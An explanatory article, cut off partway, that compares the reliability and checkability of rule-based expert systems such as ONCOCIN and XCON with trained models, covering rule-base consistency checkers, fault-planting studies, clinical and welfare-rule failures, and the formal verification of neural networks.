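# How reliable and secure are machine-learning systems compared with expert systems?

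## What are expert systems and learned systems, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying explicit rules, which people write after finding out how human experts handle a task. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from a model that a training procedure has fitted to data, usually a large collection of past examples. Organisations use both kinds to advise doctors, approve loans and filter messages, and both make mistakes. A learned system stores its knowledge as numbers rather than written rules. This difference affects how people can check each kind of system, foresee its mistakes or attack it.

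Researchers often use another pair of names, symbolic and connectionist systems. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel divide artificial intelligence this way in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The developer of a symbolic system encodes the problem directly in a model that people can read, and the paper lists expert systems as an example. A connectionist system consists of many simple processing elements connected in parallel, loosely like nerve cells, and learns its behaviour from training data. Neural networks are the main example.

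Researchers at Stanford University began developing expert systems in the mid-1960s, and the systems spread through industry in the 1980s. They let many employees of a company use the knowledge of a few experts, and vendors sold ready-made "shells" for personal computers, to which customers only had to add rules. Expert systems did poorly at tasks that people can do but cannot explain. Anyone can recognise a stop sign or a spoken word, yet nobody can write usable rules for doing so in terms of pixels or sound pressure. Connectionist systems avoid this obstacle by learning from examples. Berghoff and colleagues recount that, from about 2009, more processing power and more example data improved these systems so much that they now outperform symbolic ones in many areas. They became the main approach in vision, speech and language, while rules remained in use elsewhere, such as in the engines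 that apply a bank's or an insurer's business policies.

### Writing the rules

ONCOCIN, a program that a Stanford group built around 1980 to advise cancer doctors, illustrates how expert systems are built. The clinic treated many patients under experimental protocols, each a document of 40 to 60 pages, and a large centre might run 30 to 60 protocols at once. Busy doctors relied on memory for drug doses. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain that these documents were part of what drew them to the project, because earlier projects had taught them that experts' time is hard to get and that little happens without it. But for unusual cases the documents often contained only an instruction to refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic, so oncologists had to help write rules that had never been written down.

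*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes how knowledge gets into such a program. An expert acquires a skill through study and experience, then tries to formalize it, usually in long sessions with a knowledge engineer, who knows the software but often not the medicine. The knowledge engineer encodes the result as if-then rules. A misunderstanding between the two can go unnoticed until the program gives bad advice.

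The rules are stored in a rule base, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. An engine can work forwards, from a new fact to its consequences, or backwards, from a question to the facts needed to answer it. ONCOCIN does both. When a new laboratory result arrives, the engine applies the rules that mention it. When it receives a request for a dose, it searches for rules that conclude a dose, and if one of those needs a value nobody has entered, it works the value out from other rules or prompts the doctor for it. Because the rules and the engine are separate, the clinic can change a rule without rewriting the engine.

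Now take a much smaller clinic program with a single job: to decide from two blood counts whether to reduce a drug dose. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow. Too few white cells leave a patient open to infection, and too few platelets to bleeding. A doctor might dictate these rules, with invented figures in thousands of cells per microlitre of blood:

- If the white-cell count is below 3, reduce the dose.
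- If the platelet count is below 100, reduce the dose.
- Otherwise, give the full dose.

Suppose a patient has a white-cell count of 2.8 and a platelet count of 180. The engine finds that the white-cell condition is true, infers that the dose should come down, and can print the rule as its reason, so a doctor who disagrees can find the line they think is wrong.

ONCOCIN's own rules have the same form but finer gradations. Rule 78 applies when blood counts are too low for the full dose. It uses the smaller of two percentages, one based on the white-cell count and the other on the platelet count. For the drug DTIC, Suwa and colleagues give rules that set the white-cell percentage at 25 for one range of counts, 50 for another, and 100 by default. If the white-cell percentage is 50 and the platelet percentage is 75, the patient gets half the previous dose.

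### Fitting the weights

For the learned version nobody dictates thresholds. The clinic gathers past cases, each with the two counts and a label recording whether the doctor reduced the dose. A simple model turns the white-cell count W and the platelet count P into a score,

z = b + w₁W + w₂P,

and the score into a probability that a doctor would reduce the dose,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The program advises a reduction when p is above one half. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the weights (strictly, b is a "bias", but training sets it the same way). Training starts from arbitrary values, computes p for a past case and compares it with the label. If the doctor reduced the dose but p was 0.3, training shifts all three numbers slightly to raise p for that patient. It repeats this over all the cases, many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

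In Berghoff and colleagues' account, the developer chooses the data, the untrained model, the learning algorithm and the target performance, then alternates training with interim checks. If the model falls short, the developer starts again from different random values or changes the set-up. Once the model reaches the target, the developer runs a final test on a test set that must be independent of the training data. With 1,000 past cases, the clinic might train on 800 and hold out 200 for this test. The separation matters because a model with enough weights can reproduce its training cases perfectly and still do badly on new patients.

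Suppose training settles on b = 12, w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −0.04, again invented figures. The two versions then disagree about all three of these patients:

| White cells | Platelets | Written rules | Score z | Probability p | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 180 | reduce | −0.8 | 0.31 | full dose |
| 3.5 | 110 | full dose | 0.6 | 0.65 | reduce |
| 2.0 | 250 | reduce | −2.0 | 0.12 | full dose |

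The patient in the middle row may show the fitted model at its best. Both counts are only just acceptable, and perhaps the clinic's doctors have always been cautious in such cases without mentioning it in an interview. The model's result in the bottom row looks like a plain error. The model adds the two counts together, so plentiful platelets make up for scarce white cells, although platelets do nothing against infection. A more flexible model could avoid this error, given enough similar past cases, but it would need more weights.

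An attentive doctor can still find that flaw by reading the weights when there are only three. Deep neural networks have millions of weights or far more, arranged in layers, and no single weight means anything by itself. Berghoff and colleagues note that people usually cannot understand the reasons for such a network's outputs, even when it performs well.

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions. It writes one word or fragment at a time, usually choosing each partly at random. Developers call it an agent when it is connected to tools such as a web browser or a database, so that its output can trigger actions.

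### Where the two kinds run together

The BSI's own publications differ on which methods count as symbolic. *Security of AI-Systems* (Müller, Vogt and colleagues, 2022), a study the BSI commissioned from researchers at the German research centre DFKI, classifies methods mainly by what they process. Symbolic methods work on categories or on values with a built-in meaning, such as a temperature of 20 degrees, while sub-symbolic methods work on bare numbers such as pixel values. By that test, the clinic's fitted model handles symbols, although no person chose its weights. Support vector machines, which sort new cases using a boundary based on selected training examples, are classed as connectionist by Berghoff and colleagues but appear in the chapter on symbolic methods in *Security of AI-Systems*. The later study says the dividing line "is not sharp" and calls its own classification pragmatic.

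Decision trees show that where a system's content came from is a separate question from whether a person can read it. A tree is a series of questions leading to an answer, and an algorithm can build one from data by putting the most informative question first. If the doctors reduced the dose in 50 of 100 past cases, the uncertainty about a case before any question is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If asking whether the white-cell count is below 3 splits the cases into two groups of 50, one with 45 reductions and one with 5, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The algorithm compares this reduction in uncertainty with those from other questions, picks the question with the largest, and repeats the process within each group. The finished tree may look just like the doctor's rules, but every threshold in it came from the cases. Müller and colleagues warn that one additional training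 example can produce a very different tree. Developers often combine hundreds of trees to improve accuracy, and few people could follow the result.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each point. In the textbook example that Müller and colleagues use, smoking raises the chance of lung cancer and bronchitis, either of which can cause shortness of breath. A physician can supply the diagram and the tables, or an algorithm can estimate them from patient records. The finished network looks the same either way, and researchers disagree on whether to classify Bayesian networks as reasoning or learning.

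Case-based reasoning stores whole cases instead of general rules. To solve a new problem, the program retrieves similar old ones, adapts the most relevant solution, tests it and stores the outcome as a new case. A clinic's program would look up earlier patients with similar counts. Müller and colleagues class the method as symbolic. In their example, a bank's lending system stores cases full of personal data, so a system whose reasoning people can read can still expose private information. Many deployed systems also combine learned and rule-based parts. For instance, a neural network may turn a camera image into labels, which written rules then act on.

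### What relying on a system involves

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which is useful because it leaves sentiment out. A doctor who looks at both counts before reading the program's advice depends on it very little, while one who signs whatever it prints depends on it heavily, whether or not anyone decided that this should happen. They call a system dependable if people are justified in trusting its service. Their alternative definition is easier to test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

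That is partly the job of a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail. A system can violate its specification, as the clinic program would if someone typed 30 instead of 3. It can also follow its specification exactly when the specification is inadequate. The clinic's three rules, for example, ignore how the counts have changed since the last visit, and the ONCOCIN team found that expert-level advice depends on such trends.

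Engineers check for these failures separately. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the real setting. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, contrasts building the system right with building the correct system. Machine-learning developers cause confusion by using "validation" differently, to mean the interim checks during training.

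The specification for the rule-based clinic program can be the doctor's thresholds. For the fitted model, it may be only a rate of agreement, such as matching the doctors' decisions in 95 of every 100 held-out cases. This is also precise, and a developer can verify it, but it does not specify which five of every 100 patients may get the wrong dose.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, follows an international standard in defining reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A claim of reliability is therefore meaningless unless it states the conditions. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when the input changes slightly or is unusual. Suppose the laboratory starts to report platelets per microlitre instead of in thousands per microlitre, so that a dangerously low count of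 40 arrives as 40,000. If the white-cell count is normal, both versions of the clinic program now recommend the full dose, so neither is robust to the change.

A system can be predictable in two senses. The first is that people can work out in advance what it will do, as a doctor can with the written rules for any pair of counts. The second, used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is that the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. The paper tests this partly through calibration, meaning that a system should succeed on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. The written rules report no confidence, and they treat a white-cell count of 2.99 the same as one of 0.5. The fitted model does give a probability, but on the mislabelled platelet count it wrongly puts the chance that a doctor would reduce the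 dose at practically zero.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency, meaning whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. An agent that succeeds in a share p̂ of its attempts at a task scores (2p̂ − 1)² on that task. Success in half the attempts gives 0, in nine out of ten 0.64, and in all of them 1. Failure every time also gives 1, because the measure is designed not to depend on accuracy. Both versions of the clinic program would score 1, because fixed weights and a fixed formula return the same answer to the same counts. Learning therefore does not by itself make a system erratic. The variation that Rabanser and colleagues study occurs in agents built on language models, which write each answer partly by chance. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two questions: whether they can recover from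 a failure, and whether people can keep them under control.

Security brings in an adversary. It has three customary goals, and Berghoff and colleagues illustrate each with a learned system:

- Confidentiality is the protection of data against unauthorised access. An attacker might extract training data from a medical prediction model.
- Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An attacker might make a system produce a particular wrong output.
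- Availability means that people can use a service or its data whenever they are supposed to. An attacker might cause a spam filter to block legitimate mail.

The goals apply to both versions of the clinic program, but at different points. An attack on the integrity of the rule-based version could be as simple as changing a 3 to a 0.3 in the rule base, where a doctor reading the file might notice it. Someone could attack the fitted model by altering the past cases before training, which would change the model's three numbers without making them look any more unusual.

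Reliability and security are harder to distinguish than these definitions suggest. Müller and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that reacts badly to another vehicle's strange manoeuvre. They would call this a security breach if the other driver had exploited knowledge of how the car's software works, and a safety problem otherwise. They find the distinction "somewhat arbitrary", since the car makes the same mistake in both cases.

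## How are rule bases checked, and what do the checks miss?

Static checking looks for faults in a rule base without running it on any patients. A program compares the rules with one another to find pairs that contradict each other and situations that no rule covers. It doesn't need a specification of the correct doses, because contradictions and gaps are suspicious in any rule base, but without one it cannot show that a dose is right.

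In 1982 Suwa and colleagues at Stanford described a rule checker for ONCOCIN. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that it is generally believed to be the first of its kind. Suwa's team explains that running test patients through a program seldom guarantees an error-free rule base, even after hundreds of runs. A new expert system may also be unable to run until most of its rules are written, and by then a misunderstanding may have spread through many of them.

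### Comparing the rules

Suppose a knowledge engineer, working from hurried notes, rewrites the clinic's dosing rules. The new version treats each blood count as simply low or normal:

- R1: If white cells are low, reduce the dose.
- R2: If white cells are low and platelets are low, reduce the dose.
- R3: If white cells are low and platelets are normal, give the full dose.
- R4: If white cells and platelets are both normal, give the full dose.

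ONCOCIN's checker first collects the rules that determine the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within a particular combination. It then lists the findings those rules use, here the two counts, and builds a table with a row for every combination of their values. Finally, it enters each rule in every row where the rule's conditions hold.

| White cells | Platelets | Rules that apply | Advice | Result of the check |
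|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | R1, R2 | reduce; reduce | redundancy |
| low | normal | R1, R3 | reduce; full dose | conflict |
| normal | low | none | none | missing rule |
| normal | normal | R4 | full dose | no problem |

R1 subsumes R2, which gives the same advice under narrower conditions and so adds nothing. R3 conflicts with R1. The checker cannot determine which is wrong, but the doctor who dictated the original rules would strike out R3. The third row describes a patient at risk of bleeding, a case the engineer forgot.

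Testing could easily miss the conflict. ONCOCIN's engine stops trying rules once one has supplied a value, so if it tries R1 before R3, a test patient with low white cells and normal platelets gets the right advice. The fault shows up only when somebody later removes R1 or changes the order of the rules.

A default rule can similarly hide a gap from the checker. The clinic's original rules ended with "Otherwise, give the full dose", which covers every remaining case. If the engineer had left out the platelet rule but kept that last line, the table would have had no empty row, and patients at risk of bleeding would have received the full dose.

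Suwa and colleagues work through seven real rules for the drug cytoxan. The dose depends on whether blood counts are high enough, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. Rules 600 and 69 both apply to patients with low counts in a later cycle that is also the first since radiation, but only rule 69 lowers the dose because of the counts. Rules 667 and 67 duplicate each other. Two combinations have no rule, and in both the patient's counts are too low for the full dose. For each gap, the checker prints a proposed rule in English with the dose left blank for the oncologist to fill in.

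The team ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the oncologist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because somebody had given a rule the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues do not say how many of these errors there were, but they report that the engineers and oncologists found the tables much easier to read than individual rules, which may have been as useful as the automatic checks.

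Researchers call a checker's findings anomalies rather than errors because not all of them are mistakes. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the later book version by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives the example of a checker reporting that a rule about pregnant men is missing. Of the inconsistencies they define, only conflict is certain to be an error. A duplicate rule is harmless in ONCOCIN until somebody corrects one copy and forgets the other. But it causes errors immediately in a program that adds up evidence for a conclusion, because the same evidence counts twice.

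Engineers at Lockheed, the aerospace company, extended the method in a program called CHECK. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes how CHECK also looks for unnecessary conditions, illegal or unused values, and conclusions that the engine can never reach. A misspelt word can cause several of these problems. If one rule concludes that the patient is "high-risk" and another tests for "high risk", the second rule may never apply.

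CHECK also reports circular chains. Suppose the clinic adds one rule that reduces the dose if the patient is high-risk, and another that treats the patient as high-risk if the dose is reduced. An engine working backwards from the dose must first establish the risk, which depends on the dose, so it can loop forever. Some circular chains are harmless because the engine can get a value from outside the chain, for example when a doctor can enter the patient's risk directly.

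Comparing rules in pairs misses some conflicts because two chains of rules can start from compatible facts and reach incompatible conclusions several steps later. Lockheed's next tool, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), followed such chains and let developers declare which facts cannot be true together. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues give an example in which one rule makes anything new and big expensive, while another makes anything broken and big not expensive. The rules conflict only if something, such as a truck, is new, big and broken. The designers wanted EVA to ask the developer whether such a truck could exist and to record the answer for later checks. They also hoped it would handle rule bases written in any language, which proved too ambitious. By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing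 EVA and nobody was using it.

### How the work grows

The clinic's table has four rows because it covers two findings. Every further two-valued finding doubles the number of rows, so n findings give 2ⁿ rows, and twenty give 1,048,576. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each row, working eight hours every day, would need about a year.

Splitting the rules by decision makes checking manageable. If the twenty findings fall into five independent decisions with four findings each, the checker needs five tables of 16 rows, or 80 rows in total. But splitting works only when the decisions are independent, and a checker that follows chains of rules has to recombine the separated rules.

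KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg began at AT&T Bell Laboratories, works out every minimal set of inputs that would lead to each conclusion. Each input may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter, so n inputs could produce up to 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because someone would first have to write rules that distinguish all those cases. Later experience mostly supported him. Preece reports that a base of 570 rules produced 35,000 sets and took ten hours of computing. Preece also reports that when Boeing analysed seven of its own systems with a later version of the tool, none came near the worst case. The tool found faults in them, although it needed a great deal of computing to run.

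COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montreal, saves work by considering only combinations of findings that existing rules suggest are related. Preece, who helped develop it, concedes that if the engineer never related two findings in a rule, COVER may not detect that a rule about them is missing. Suppose the clinic's drug leaves the body through the kidneys, but no clinic rule mentions kidneys. A checker of this kind would have no basis for testing the case of a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the program would give that patient the same dose as anyone else with the same blood counts.

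When people call expert systems brittle, they usually mean that a program may perform well on the cases its developers foresaw and then, without warning, give confident but nonsensical answers just outside them. A static checker can find gaps between existing rules, but it contains no medical knowledge, so it can't detect that the rules of a medical system leave out a whole organ.

The number of paths to test also grows quickly as rules are added. Preece reports that researchers working on ONCOCIN counted the paths through parts of its rule base and found that the minimum number rose from 30 with 4 rules to 8,163 with 29. A single realistic test could contain 20 measurements from each of 10 clinic visits, and someone would have to decide the right advice for every visit.

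### How many faults the checks find

The best measurements come from an experiment on GIBUS, a 207-rule system that a French company built for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet started with a version that had already passed validation. They had people who had built such systems plant 77 plausible faults across three copies, then tried three tools on each copy. One tool checked for inconsistencies and another for missing knowledge. The third generated test cases, which the researchers ran on the faulty copies and on the original.

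| Kind of fault | Planted | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Testing | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
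| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All faults | 77 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 55 |

No single tool found more than 40 percent of the faults, but the three together found 71 percent. Of the 55 faults detected, 31 were each found by only one tool, so all three were worth using. For example, the completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, and the other two tools found none.

The row for wrong numbers is the most worrying. If somebody types 30 instead of 3 as the clinic's white-cell threshold, the rules still cover every case without conflict. Only a test can expose the slip, and only if a test patient's count falls between 3 and 30. The GIBUS tests did not aim for values near the thresholds, and even the largest set was designed to exercise only 46 percent of the rules. Better tests would presumably have found more of these faults. But in one of the three copies, the largest set of cases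 exposed fewer faults than a smaller set, and Preece and colleagues could not explain why.

Interpreting the static checks' results took less time than interpreting the test results. A person needed about two hours per copy for the consistency checker, four hours for the completeness checker and two days for the tests. These figures exclude the time experts would spend supplying background knowledge or correct answers, because the researchers had no access to experts and used the original version of GIBUS as their answer key. This also limits what can be concluded from the detection rates. The answer key made tiny numerical differences easier to spot than they would be for a human expert, and any mistake about batteries in the original GIBUS would have been counted as correct.

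An earlier study at the University of Minnesota seems to suggest the opposite. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips. Manual testing was laborious but highly effective, whereas their consistency checker did poorly. Preece and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Minnesota system was small enough to test exhaustively, unlike most working systems, and because the checker could only compare rules in pairs. They doubt that size alone explains the difference. Their explanation is reasonable but untested, because nobody ran both sets of tools on both systems.

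Other studies suggest that working rule bases contain such faults. Preece and his colleagues at Concordia ran COVER on systems from several fields and found real, potentially serious faults in every one. The simplest checks, such as those for illegal values and conditions that can never hold, found the largest share. At SAIC, an American contractor, Miller, Hayes and Mirsky gave developers and subject experts two rule bases from the nuclear power industry with planted faults. Both groups did significantly better with an enhanced version of COVER than by inspecting the rules by hand.

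Static checks and tests also work better when the checks come first. Researchers planted ten errors in ONCOCIN's rules that an expert considered likely, and a purpose-built test-case generator exposed five. Redundant rules can hide an error from such tests, since a correct copy may supply the answer that a damaged copy should have given. Preece concludes that developers should remove such anomalies before testing.

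### Consistent rules that are wrong

None of these checks would catch the error if the doctor had set the white-cell threshold at 2 when it should have been 3. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, attribute this difficulty to the fact that an expert system is both software and a model of someone's knowledge. The model can be wrong even if engineers have completely verified the software.

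Some researchers tried to go further and prove that a rule-based program could never reach a forbidden state. They succeeded with noughts and crosses and with a textbook program for packing groceries, but even these proofs took a great deal of effort. Such proofs also need a formal specification, which is hard to obtain when the program is meant to imitate an expert's judgement. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, suggested checking the program against a minimum standard instead, because experts who cannot specify the best answer may still agree on what would be unacceptable. The clinic's doctors might argue about the right dose at a white-cell count of 2.8 and still agree that nobody with a count of 0.5 should get the full dose.

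Validation beyond that minimum requires known correct answers, and Preece thinks that many, perhaps most, of the fields that use expert systems do not have them. Developers can treat one expert's opinion as correct, but the expert may be wrong. Or they can ask independent specialists to judge answers from the program and from people without knowing which is which.

The best-known evaluation of the second kind, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979, tested MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Specialists from outside Stanford assessed MYCIN's treatments for patients with meningitis alongside those chosen by Stanford doctors. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable at least as often as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, but they also rejected many of the faculty's choices. When experts disagree like this, a program's score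 reflects their disagreements as well as the program's errors, which makes it hard to tell how often the program was right.

Even simple agreement can mislead. Suppose the clinic program and a doctor agree on 90 of 100 patients, but each recommends the full dose 90 percent of the time. Two people who handed out advice at random in those proportions would agree on 82 percent of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The kappa statistic, which Preece lists among the standard measures, corrects for this:

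κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and p_c the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90 percent sounded a good deal better.

A laboratory score also doesn't reflect the setting in which people will use the program. Preece judged that the first evaluation of MYCIN missed important flaws because nobody had tried the program in the field. Test cases can also cover too little of the work, as they did for XCON, which Digital Equipment used to configure customers' orders for its VAX computers.

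### Rules in daily use

XCON went into service anyway and became one of the most celebrated commercial expert systems. Its rules described Digital's products, so somebody had to change them whenever the company changed or added a product. The rule base grew into the thousands, too many for an engineer editing one rule to remember all the others that affected the same order. A forgotten duplicate of the edited rule could then keep producing outdated results. Digital eventually reorganised XCON's rules under a stricter method of writing them. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that it is also hard to decide when to validate a system that keeps evolving, because any result describes a rule base that may already have changed.

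A rule can also stop working even if nobody has changed it. Hospitals use rules to remind doctors of overdue tests and warn them about dangerous drug combinations. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Adam Wright and colleagues investigated an alert that should have prompted doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on long-term amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The hospital had changed the drug's internal code, but the rule still looked for the old one. The alert kept appearing for patients whose records carried the old code but never appeared for those who started the drug later. The alerts therefore declined gradually, and nobody noticed for years, because doctors can't see a missing alert the way they see a false one.

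Rerunning a check for illegal values, like CHECK's, against the new list of drug codes might have caught that fault. The hospital could also have monitored how often the alert fired. Neither precaution is difficult, but both require someone to recognize that a finished rule can stop working.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not depend on a broken rule. From the mid-2010s until 2019, the government automatically compared tax and welfare records to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. Where the scheme had no better data, it divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings.

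In an invented example, a person was out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reported no income and received benefits, then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Averaging the annual total of $26,000 gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation showed $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The person appeared to owe money despite having reported their income accurately, and had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

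A static checker would have found nothing wrong with the averaging rule, because it contradicted no other rule and produced an answer for everyone. Tests comparing the program's output with its written instructions would also have passed, because the division was correct. In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis, since an average over a year does not establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

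## Why do the same checks fail on a trained network, and what can be proved about one?

ONCOCIN's checker looked for patients whom no rule covered and for rules that contradicted each other. A trained network cannot have either fault, because it produces exactly one output for every input. If someone drew up the clinic's table for the fitted model, each row would contain one recommendation and the checker would find no problems, even though the model's output for a patient with a white-cell count of 2.0 is the full dose.

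Developers therefore have to compare a network with something outside it. This is difficult for several reasons, only some of which come from learning.

### Why a network is hard to check

Nobody can write a full specification of "contains a pedestrian". Someone would have to decide whether cyclists, people in wheelchairs, posters of people and a child half hidden behind a parked car count, and then express every decision in terms of pixels. Developers instead train the network on labelled pictures and measure how many it gets right among others kept out of training. Berghoff and colleagues point out that this score gives no formal assurance of correctness, and that a network can score well because of coincidences in the training data.

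The specification is missing because of the task, however, and a rule-based pedestrian detector would need one just as much. People also train networks for tasks that they can specify, at least in part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools for proving properties of networks. Some of its test problems use networks that predict how electricity should flow through a grid, and engineers know how much power each line can carry.

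Requirements are harder to trace to specific parts of a network than of a rule base, whatever the task. In the clinic's rule base, the requirement to protect patients from bleeding corresponds to the line about platelets. An auditor can trace the requirement to the line and back, and can question any line that matches no requirement. In the fitted model, the platelet weight of −0.04 enters every patient's score together with the other two numbers, so no part of the model corresponds to the bleeding requirement alone. A doctor can still work out the combined effect of three numbers, but not of the millions in a deep network. Berghoff and colleagues warn that people can therefore usually detect tampering only when the network misbehaves, not by inspecting it. This obstacle comes from training, but mainly from training large models. A small decision tree learned from data largely avoids it because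 anyone can read its thresholds.

Retraining causes a related problem. Suppose the clinic retrains its model with more cases like the patient whose white-cell count was 2.0, and b rises from 12 to 15 while the other weights stay the same. That patient's score rises from −2 to 1, and the model now correctly advises a lower dose. But the score of a patient with a white-cell count of 4 and a platelet count of 150, both acceptable, also rises from −2 to 1, and that patient's dose is lowered unnecessarily. If the doctor raised the platelet threshold in the written rules from 100 to 120, only patients with platelet counts between those figures could get different advice, and anyone could work that out beforehand.

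Edits to big rule bases such as XCON's had side effects too, so the contrast is weaker there. But a program can at least list the rules that mention a changed item. Nobody can make such a list for a changed weight, so developers have to repeat all their tests and proofs after retraining a network.

The obstacle people mention most often is the number of possible inputs. Berghoff and colleagues calculate this number for VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. Each input picture has 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value, which makes 1,204,224 bits. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible pictures, a number with more than 362,000 digits, and training covers almost none of them.

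The number of different cases the inputs fall into matters more than the number of possible inputs, which would be just as large for a rule-based program that took the same pictures. A laboratory could report white-cell counts to ten decimal places, and the clinic's table would still need only two rows for them, because the rules only test whether a count is below 3. A network also treats many inputs alike, but training sets the boundaries between the cases. There are far more of these boundaries than in a rule base, and nobody knows in advance where they are. A small change to a picture can move it across one, which makes adversarial examples possible.

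Nobody can verify ordinary programs in general either, as computer scientists sometimes point out. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. In this respect a typical network is easier than a typical program, because once training has fixed the weights, the network performs a known series of multiplications, additions and comparisons and then stops, whereas a program with loops may run forever.

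But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and engineers don't need one. They prove things about particular programs, often ones written with a proof in mind. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that its code follows its specification. They could do this piece by piece because each function had a stated job. A tangled, undocumented program would be about as hard to check as a network. Checking either one depends mainly on having a written record of what each part is meant to do, in a form others can check, and training doesn't produce one.

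### Robustness around one input

Since nobody can specify a pedestrian, researchers usually try to prove something weaker that they can state exactly. Local robustness means that the class stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a chosen one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual formulation. Let x* be the chosen picture, y its class, and fᵢ(x) the network's score for class i on picture x. The network is robust at x* if

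f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every other class i, whenever ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

The distance is often the largest change to any single value. With ε = 1/255, for example, every colour value in the picture may go up or down by one brightness step, all at the same time.

This property concerns only one picture, so a proof gives no assurance about the next one. It also doesn't require the class to be correct, so a network can robustly mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post. It resembles Rushby's minimum standard for expert systems because people can agree that changing the brightness by one step shouldn't change the answer, even if they can't define the right answer.

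A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it confirms every property that holds.

The clinic's fitted model can be checked with a pocket calculator. One patient has a white-cell count of 3.5 and a platelet count of 110, and the laboratory's measurements may be off by up to 0.1 and 2 respectively. The score z = 12 − 2W − 0.04P is lowest when both counts are at their highest (12 − 7.2 − 4.48 = 0.32) and highest when both are at their lowest (0.88). The score is positive across this range, so no measurement error within those limits can change the advice to reduce the dose.

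### Bounds and branches

Deeper networks are harder to check because their formulas have bends. Most of the networks in this research use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum s of their inputs and output max(0, s), meaning s if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The simplest way to try to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 is to pass ranges through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit also outputs at most 1, so together they give at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once. The first reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

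Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the network's output never exceeds 1.

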